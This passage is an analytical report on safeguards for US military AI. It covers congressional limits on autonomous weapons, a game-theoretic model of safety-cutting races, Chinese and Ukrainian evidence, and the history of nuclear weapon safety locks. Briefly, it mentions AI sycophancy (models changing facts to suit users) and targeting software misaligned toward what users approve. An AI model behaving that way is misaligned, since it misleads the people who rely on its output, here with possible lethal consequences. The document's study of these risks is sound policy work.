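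GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth issued the AI strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused these answers. The working council had already stopped meeting during the Biden administration. Weak follow-through on voluntary guidance predates the push for speed, although the strategy gives project teams less reason to fix it.

The Marine Corps reported that tools for applying Responsible AI were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. A binding rule would not have solved either problem by itself.

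GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. By 22 October, only eight days after publication, it had done neither. It had also set no date for doing so, and did not answer when NPR asked for one. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier advice on coordinating AI work and staffing.

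### What Congress has put into law

A statute is the only kind of domestic rule that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive and a new Secretary cannot rewrite. If Congress forbids a use, an "any lawful use" clause in a supplier's contract no longer covers it, even if no company objects.

So far Congress has used this power sparingly. Trump signed the defence act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025, about three weeks before the AI strategy came out. Its section 1061, on reporting waivers of Directive 3000.09, bears most directly on the board. The Pentagon would apparently have to tell the defence committees if the board waived the directive's senior review for a drone, but section 1061 would not require a report if the board waived the AI testing manual for software that ranks targets. The act also ordered the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems, which limits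 who may supply AI but not what the military may do with it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more extensive limits on AI for fiscal year 2027. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly on human authority over lethal force. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee's draft would bar the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The monitoring ban could cover analysis of personal data that agencies may now lawfully buy.

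Liang notes that the draft's ban on using AI to decide on a nuclear launch does not cover using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid that in a separate bill.

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so a report in Small Wars Journal overstates the directive when it says that Kelly's amendment, by putting it into law, would block any attempt to remove people from the kill chain. If the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" were in a statute, the board could not waive it, but a future Pentagon could still decide that very little judgment was appropriate. The draft's more specific requirements, such as a way to stop the weapon, would be harder to reinterpret.

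The committee approved its bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, despite the amendment, because of the bill's overall cost. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, notes that the House draft was meant to speed up deployment, make the workforce more AI-literate and update policies on autonomous weapons but, unlike the Senate draft, did not strengthen the requirements for human control.

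On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. Its testing provisions appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and include sections on deputy directors for the operational test office, access to that office's annual reports, and an alternative testing pathway for selected programmes. Another section covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The Senate committee's limits will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes them, and only in the form it gives them.

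## Whether competition pushes militaries to deploy before systems are safe

Hegseth defends faster approvals by arguing that military AI is a race, and critics fear that such a race would push militaries to deploy systems before they are safe. Suppose two rival states are each developing a drone that picks its own targets. Neither knows how far the other has got, and each fears coming second. Testing takes months, so one side shortens its trials to get ahead, and the other does the same to avoid falling behind. Neither gains a lead, because both made the same cut, and both understand their drones less well than they would have with longer trials.

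Competition can push militaries to deploy AI before it is safe even if none of them is reckless. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma: much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, and they respond. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies this idea to military AI in two ways. One is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces field systems before they have finished testing them. The other is pressure to speed up combat. If one side drops a human check to save ten seconds, the other may feel that it has to follow. In 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading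 when prices move too quickly, but states have no regulator above them to impose similar rules.

### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the first of these worries into a small model. They had in mind teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that the model could suit other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. Its rules are short:

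- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a ceiling, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

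The ceiling *µ* on teams' capabilities determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that abandons every precaution gains one point. That point nearly always decides the race if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.1, but rarely does if they range from 0 to 10.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. For two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

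If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here that equals 2/2, or 1, so both teams take full precautions. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005, but it would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which exactly cancels the gain.

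If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *x*/2, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team wins with a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, again up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the weaker team gets nothing from a rival's success, so it would accept almost any risk to overtake. The leader has to cut its own safety until the other team could overtake it only by abandoning safety entirely. The average chance of disaster rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

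The next table follows one pair of teams, A with a capability of 1.4 and B with 1.1. Team A wins in every row.

| What the teams know | A's safety level | B's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.70 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Both | 0.30 | 0 | 70% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because it shows both teams that the race is close. If A's capability were 1.9 and B's 0.4, knowledge would make the race safer. With both figures public, A could see that B could not catch up, and would take full precautions. If A knew only its own figure, it would take fewer, leaving a 5% chance of disaster. At these settings, openness increases the risk in close races more than it reduces it in lopsided ones.

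Changing one setting at a time gives the following average risks.

| Setting | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| The ceiling *µ* falls to 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be highly skilled and therefore careful. Full information is not always the worst case, since it can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and skill matters little (low *µ*).

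### Which assumptions produce the result

The model's result depends largely on its scoring rule, which subtracts safety from capability. Under this rule, every precaution slows a team down without improving what it builds. Some military checks are like that, such as a second signature on a form. But a trial that reveals that a drone confuses tractors with tanks also helps the team build a better weapon.

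The rule also treats safety work as the main thing a team can cut to go faster. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as a case study and names eight bottlenecks, including testing, cultural inertia, industrial problems and the difficulty of integrating new systems with old ones. An army that cancelled its trials would still face the other seven, so it might gain much less time than in the model.

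A further assumption is that one team wins and the race ends. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that military AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. If a lead lasts four months, it is not worth skipping six months of testing to get it, except perhaps during a war. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft, where the advantage depends on factories and practical know-how. Leads in military drones probably fall somewhere in between, since rivals can easily copy the software but not the supply chains.

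The model also includes only one kind of disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. A faulty weapon is more likely to harm the soldiers who use it and the civilians near its target. An army has more reason to be careful than the model implies when its own troops are in danger, and may have less when foreign civilians are.

Finally, each team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real programme managers rarely do, because they have to test a new system to measure its risk.

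The model therefore shows that sensible teams can choose a high risk of disaster even when they all want to avoid one. Its percentages don't measure how likely this is for any actual pair of armed forces.

### The case for speed

In the Department of War strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". In the same passage, he judged that the risks of delay outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Officials were to settle trade-offs involving risk "as if we were at war". Emil Michael, whom Hegseth put in charge of much of this work, likewise said that "Speed defines victory in the AI era", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

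The wish to move faster predates this administration. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the current Directive 3000.09, was also worried about China. She complained of a "too-slow shift" in American military innovation and wanted systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many".

Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, so nobody can check his comparison as stated. Which risk is greater must also vary from tool to tool, because imperfect alignment could mean a chatbot that ignores a formatting instruction or targeting software that learned to rank highly whatever its users tend to approve.

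His more detailed argument is about learning. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". On this view, early fielding is a kind of test, and a better one than a trial on a range because it involves real users and real enemies. The argument is persuasive for tools whose mistakes are frequent, visible and do little harm, such as software that orders spare parts, because a logistics officer will notice a wrong order within a week. It is much less persuasive for rare or hidden errors, since a drone's crew, for example, may never learn what the drone hit.

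Hegseth also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating this technology. In the racing model, a team with a clear lead can take precautions with the least risk of losing. He could answer that the lead is narrow, or that it would vanish if the Pentagon slowed down, but the strategy includes no estimate of its size.

### Whether a rushed weapon is worth having

Horowitz argues that armed forces don't gain by fielding weapons that don't work. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that unsafe or unreliable weapons "by definition don't work well", and that commanders whose lives depend on them have strong reasons to get them right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and that the difficulty of validating AI has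 been a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. If he is right, distrust of AI slows its deployment even without formal rules.

Distrust prevents premature deployment only if people distrust the right systems. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first overrate a new technology, then underrate it after it disappoints them, and ideally end with an accurate view. In the first phase, a commander may demand a tool because it seems better than it is. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders than soldiers in the field, because the training and standard procedures that keep soldiers sceptical of software do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

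Horowitz also expects the pressure to differ between states. He argues that a nuclear power confident that its forces would survive a first strike has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems than one without that confidence. If he is right, fear of losing those forces would erode safety more than the desire to be first.

Scharre agrees that armed forces want reliable equipment, but points out that they also accept accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. An organisation used to such losses may tolerate a risky new system if it seems valuable enough.

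His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. One danger was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this but, under schedule pressure, carried out 33. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a V-22 crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

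The V-22 shows that a military can cut tests even on an aircraft its own troops will fly in, which is less likely on Horowitz's argument. It does not show that foreign competition was the cause, because the deadline was about funding in Washington. Similarly, the F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, a decision that a senior Pentagon official later called "acquisition malpractice". The F-35 still took 25 years to get from concept to first operational deployment, so even a slow programme can rush its most important steps.

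American and Soviet submarine fleets competed directly during the Cold War, and Scharre notes that the Soviet and later Russian fleet has had a much higher accident rate. Both navies faced the same kind of pressure, so pressure alone cannot explain the difference. Scharre attributes the American record to strict procedures, including a programme called SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up only after it lost the submarine USS Thresher and everyone aboard in 1963.

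### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre's article opens by denying that an AI arms race exists. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year, and in an arms race it exceeds 10%. Bloomberg Government put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition".

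Even if the Pentagon had doubled that $5 billion in a single year, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7%. By Wallace's measure, AI could hardly cause an arms race until it took up a much larger share of spending. The measure helps rebut claims that states are ruining themselves to keep up. But it is a poor guide to safety, because skipping a test adds nothing to an army's spending and usually reduces it. Scharre draws the same distinction and thinks the danger of shortcuts is real regardless of spending.

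He and Arbel and Tokson also think the word "race" itself does harm. If American officials announce a race, Chinese officials have reason to believe them and speed up, which confirms the announcement. Scharre advises governments to avoid such talk and advertise their testing instead, for example by paying for visibly expensive test ranges. That advice assumes that rivals notice what the other side says and builds, and the Chinese evidence gives some support for this.

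### What Chinese writing and procurement show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes a daily newspaper that prints only what officials approve. An article on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, by Liu, reports that a later article treated models that change the facts to suit a user's opinions as a severe threat.

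Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found many similar articles in a keyword search of more than 145,000 pieces from the newspaper. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects greater interest in AI generally, since the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles that gave the commander the final say rose from about 5% to 6%. The number linking AI to the quality of its data rose faster, from 9 to 77.

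An official newspaper prints what the institution is willing to say in public, and cautious statements are easy to make. But specialists share the concern. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese defence experts worried about developing trustworthy AI, securing networks and keeping communications open in a major war. American officers also complain about these problems.

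Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 and examined those for command, intelligence and targeting. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. In others, it asked for software to find submarines, track satellites or assess bomb damage from drone pictures. Many requests had deadlines of only three to six months.

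Probasco and colleagues read such deadlines as a sign that many of the requests were probably for prototypes, not that the military was in too much of a hurry to test. The budgets were mostly small, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. A prototype built in four months can still be tested for two years afterwards. The requests do not show which products worked or whether any unit adopted them. This part of the research also largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, and it did not cover classified purchases. The data therefore do not show whether China is cutting tests to beat the United States.

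Probasco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that China's short timelines should encourage American leaders to reform their own procurement. They also recommend responsible adoption and talks with Beijing. Still, a security dilemma would begin this way, with one side treating the other's experiments as a reason to hurry.

Lim identifies a danger to Chinese systems that has little to do with the United States. President Xi Jinping has purged so many generals that only two members of the seven-seat Central Military Commission remain, including Xi. Officers who have seen their superiors purged may exaggerate their units' readiness, and decision-support software that learns from their reports will learn the exaggerations. The leadership knows about the problem, since rules the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against fabricated training results, but Lim found no article that connected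 it to AI. Software that uses sensor data, such as submarine-tracking software, is much less exposed.

### Autonomy in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of combat speeding up the use of autonomy. Ukrainian pilots flew small attack drones by video link, and Russian jamming kept cutting it. One solution was to connect the drone to its pilot by a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which cannot be jammed but can break. Another was last-mile autonomy. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can now continue to a target if they lose contact in the final kilometre, using software trained on a library of permitted targets.

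Such a drone may only be finishing an attack on a vehicle its pilot picked. But Arbel and Tokson write that both sides now also use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission.

Horowitz's point about unreliable weapons has less force here, as an invented example shows. A unit launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them, which all miss. The other 30 hit. Software that finds the right vehicle half the time would add 35 hits, for a total of 65. That software is unreliable, but it more than doubles the unit's hits because the jammed drones would otherwise all fail. It might also send 10% of the jammed drones, or seven, into the wrong object. The unit therefore has a strong reason to field the software at once, even though people living nearby have reason to want more tests.

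The pressure on Ukraine came from visible daily losses, whereas in the racing argument states cut safety because they fear what a rival might build. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a country at war will accept immature autonomy, but weaker evidence about countries at peace. Public sources do not give error rates for these drones, so it is also unclear how much deploying them quickly has reduced safety.

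Hegseth said in September 2026 that Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". An American unit in peacetime can also update its systems quickly, but it lacks the daily results that Ukrainian engineers use to see which updates worked.

### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Replicator was the Pentagon's first large attempt to field autonomous systems against a deadline. Hicks announced it in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of inexpensive drones within 24 months to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the program's funding was uncertain and its details vague, and that it would probably force early decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to use.

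When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon has not published an account of how it tested the drones, so the public record does not show whether anyone cut trials to save time. The shortfall is evidence against the simplest version of the racing argument, that fear of a rival is enough to get systems into the field early. Fear of China led the Pentagon to announce a deadline, but ordinary problems with buying and building equipment seem to have mattered more.

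The next, larger attempt began on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that is to put one four-star officer in charge of both buying and using drones. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, an interim team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France later won the war.

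The command's main deadline is not until October 2027. Under a one-page memo of 30 November 2026, the team had to issue guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. No public report yet shows whether it met the 4 December deadline. None of the milestones in Vincent's account concerns testing. That may reflect the memo's purpose, since a new headquarters needs a commander before it needs to plan tests.

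Putting buyers and users in one organisation should help faults reach engineers quickly, but it could also leave fewer people who can object without annoying their own commander. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law, and this delegation could also affect safety later. The command's weapons would still come under Directive 3000.09 unless the Barrier Removal Board or the Deputy Secretary waived the relevant parts.

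The best American evidence for the racing argument is the January strategy, in which Hegseth gave a race as his reason and listed testing among the things to speed up. That is evidence of intent, but his largest known cut, to the operational test office, came eight months earlier, and he justified it by citing duplication and cost, not competition with China.

### The missile gap

States can also race to catch up with a rival that is not ahead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians and newspapers spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. That August, an American spy satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between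 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was only a handful, fewer than the dozens of missiles the United States had.

Fear of Soviet missiles had already changed how the US Air Force handled testing. It built bases, trained crews and manufactured its Atlas missile while engineers were still working on the design, a practice it called concurrency. Concurrency began before Sputnik, so the false estimates of a missile gap did not cause it, but they made it harder to argue for slowing down. In 1963 and 1964, four Atlas silos blew up during propellant-loading exercises. Haste may have contributed, but liquid-fuelled missiles were dangerous even when engineers had plenty of time. After the supposed gap disappeared, the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services.

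The episode complicates the racing model's warning about information. In the model, a team that knows nothing about its rival assumes its rival is average and stays calm. American officials in the late 1950s also knew very little, but they planned for the worst. In the earlier example of lopsided teams, A has a capability of 1.9 and B has 0.4. A would win even with full precautions, so it can take them if it knows B's capability. But if A wrongly believes B has reached 1.8, it will cut its safety level to 0.1 to protect a lead it thinks is tiny, and accept a 90% chance of disaster.

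Accurate information would have made that race safer, as the satellite photographs did for the argument over missiles. Military AI is harder to observe, because satellite images can be used to count launchers but not to tell whether a targeting program works. The thousands of Chinese procurement requests show what the PLA asked for, but not what it received.

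## How nuclear weapons safety controls were adopted and resisted

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and must never explode at any other time. Engineers call this the "always/never" problem. The two demands conflict, because each lock or switch that guards against an accident is also a part that could fail in war. The conflict became acute in the late 1950s, when fear of Soviet missiles hurried the Atlas missile into service and led American commanders to keep bombs ready for immediate use.

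Early nuclear bombs mostly avoided the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because their nuclear material sat in a separate capsule that the crew inserted during flight. A crash before then could set off only the conventional explosive. From 1957 the Air Force received sealed-pit weapons, which hold the nuclear material and the explosive together in one casing. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified records.

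Carl Carlson, who worked at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical systems of American nuclear weapons, was less confident. In a 1959 study he described safety as "playing percentages". He also warned that a government might mistake an accident for the start of a war. In the same month as Carlson's study, General Thomas Power, whose Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the bombers and long-range missiles, wrote about finding "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction.

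### How the main controls work

Permissive action links are coded locks that keep part of a weapon's arming circuit disconnected until someone enters the right numbers, so a thief or a disobedient crew cannot use the weapon. Missiles can have a similar lock on their launch systems. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling a Minuteman III to cocking a pistol. A code prepares the missile, and the two-person crew must then cast a "launch vote" before it can fly.

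The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Strategic Air Command had such a policy by 1959, and a Sandia report of October 1961 recommended the rule as a general safeguard, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The rule gives no protection if the two people conspire or one falls asleep.

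The Pentagon screens people who will have access to nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Officials first check medical, criminal and work records. Supervisors then watch for drinking, drug use or erratic behaviour and can suspend someone immediately. The screening continues throughout the job because a stable recruit may later become ill or fall into debt. It relies on people reporting their own problems, which they may not do if they fear for their careers.

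One-point safety concerns the conventional explosive around a weapon's nuclear core. The weapon works as designed only if the explosive detonates at several points almost simultaneously and squeezes the core evenly. If detonation starts at any single point, for example because of a fire or a bullet, a one-point-safe weapon has almost no chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT, though the explosion can still scatter plutonium.

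The electrical safety design keeps stray energy away from the detonators. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, describe the assumptions behind older weapons. Designers expected a fire to melt soldered joints and break the circuit, for example, but had no technical basis for relying on that. Sandia's later design uses three principles:

- Isolation: a barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation. The only ways through it are "strong links", rugged switches that normally stay shut to energy from outside.
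- Incompatibility: a strong link responds only to a pattern of pulses, often 24 of them, that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Most lock after one wrong pattern.
- Inoperability: a "weak link", such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to fire, fails before the barrier does.

In a burning aircraft, a damaged cable might send current to the weapon. The strong link would block the current because it lacked the right pattern. As the fire got hotter, the capacitor would melt, so the weapon could no longer fire its detonators even if the barrier later failed.

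Sandia kept these safety switches separate from the coded locks because the two should operate at different times. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a declassified history, retired safety manager Stevens (2001) explains that a crew should open the lock as soon as a valid order arrives, so that it is ready. The safety switch should stay off until as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target.

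### Locks for weapons in Europe

The coded lock began as a safety device for demolition charges. Most warheads could carry a sensor that detected the motion of flight, but a demolition charge never flies. Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch that closed only after a set series of pulses, which could take the place of that motion. Colleagues described it in 1960 to Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December, Agnew travelled to Europe with members of Congress, who came home critical of how loosely the United States controlled the weapons assigned to its allies' forces. Agnew realised that the switch could help tighten that control.

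Many officers disagreed. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and some official studies in 1961 concluded that existing security was enough. Stevens recalls that the armed services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link."

President John F. Kennedy settled the matter on 6 June 1962. In The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American units. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims:

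- stopping a psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis;
- making a captured weapon useless.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions already met the first aim in part, and that the last would need weapons that destroyed themselves if tampered with. He answered the objection about readiness by saying that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency the government could release it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore readiness to its 1962 level. This made the lock easier for commanders to accept, but the lock would add little protection if officials released the codes early in a crisis.

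The programme received $23 million, and in March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the highest national priority. The armed services' worries about reliability had some basis, as the batteries and chargers for the early locks began to give trouble. Sandia engineers in Europe had to fix them while dealing with strong resentment from the troops.

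### Whether the launch code was eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover long-range missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the US Department of Defense postponed a decision on locks for the new Minuteman missile until a feasibility report was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The Minuteman launch centres later had panels for an eight-digit enabling code.

Bruce Blair, who according to the National Park Service served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and worked as a Minuteman launch officer, said that SAC had set this code to 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, believed he had ensured that the missiles had working locks. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's account of telling McNamara about the zeros, to which McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

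The Air Force disputed the story in a document for Congress, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own records. A technical manual in force from June 1973 states that the switches will be at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for changing them. SAC's declassified history for 1977 describes a project, Rivet Save, to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would receive it only with a launch order.

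Blair has the better evidence. The words "under normal conditions" could allow for a different code in wartime, but it is hard to see how a crew would have entered one if the checklist never told them to. Knowing the code would still not have let a lone officer launch a missile, because both crew members had to turn keys.

SAC made the change to save money. It wanted fewer launch crews, so each would be on duty more often, and it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, but an enabling code that neither officer knew made up for it. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years while the Air Force knowingly ignored it.

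### Three bomber crashes

During the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy its whole bomber force on the ground. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but three crashes of these airborne bombers particularly influenced safety.

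On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs of about four megatons each. Cords attached to one bomb pulled out its safety pins, much as they would have in a real attack. A generator supplied power, the parachute opened and a battery switched on, but the arming switch was still at "safe" and the bomb did not explode. The second bomb's parachute failed to open. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts.

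In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe at Goldsboro in 1961, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Stevens describes a 1962 incident in which staff unloaded four bombs from an aircraft on alert and found their arming switches set to "armed". After seven months, an investigator traced the cause to a loose nut that had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming wire. The Pentagon did not class this as an accident. If the same fault had been present at Goldsboro, that last safeguard might already have failed.

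The Goldsboro crash sped up a repair that engineers had already designed. A kit to remove the cords was on its way to the Air Force when the bomber crashed, and SAC withdrew this type of bomb from duty until crews had installed the kit. The flights continued for another seven years (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling aircraft above Palomares in southern Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield, so one-point safety held. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. Strategic Air Command then cut back its airborne alert. Stevens gives cost as one reason and adds that land-based and submarine missiles had taken over the most urgent targets.

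On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule, Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs, and the explosives again spread plutonium without a nuclear yield. SAC ended the airborne alert the next day, according to Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). Later designs also began to use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by impact or fire.

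### The limits set in 1968

Before 1968 a typical requirement put the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at no more than one in a million, but did not say whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 could have a risk of 1 in 100. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, thought that politically unacceptable. On 14 March 1968 he issued two clearer limits for the period before launch:

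- in normal storage and operation, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime;
- in an abnormal environment such as a fire or crash, one in a million each time a weapon is exposed.

Wolfgang presents these limits as a response to the accidents, including Thule. But Stevens dates the discussions behind them to 1967, before the Thule accident, so Thule may have made the work more urgent but did not start it.

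Suppose a country keeps 10,000 weapons for 30 years and has one accident a year, each involving four weapons.

| Source of risk over 30 years | Calculation | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 10,000 weapons × 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Accidents | 120 exposures × 1 in a million | About 1 in 8,300 |
| Both together | | About 1 in 7,700 |

Accidents account for more than nine-tenths of the total, so the most effective way to lower it would be to have fewer accidents, as SAC did when it ended the flights. The result also depends on every weapon meeting the limit. If older weapons had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in each accident, the risk over the 30 years would be about 11%.

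The National Security Archive gives the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for 10,000 weapons. This matches the limit for normal conditions if a weapon lasts ten years. Walske's limit for accidents applied to each exposure, so the annual risk depends on how many weapons are in accidents that year.

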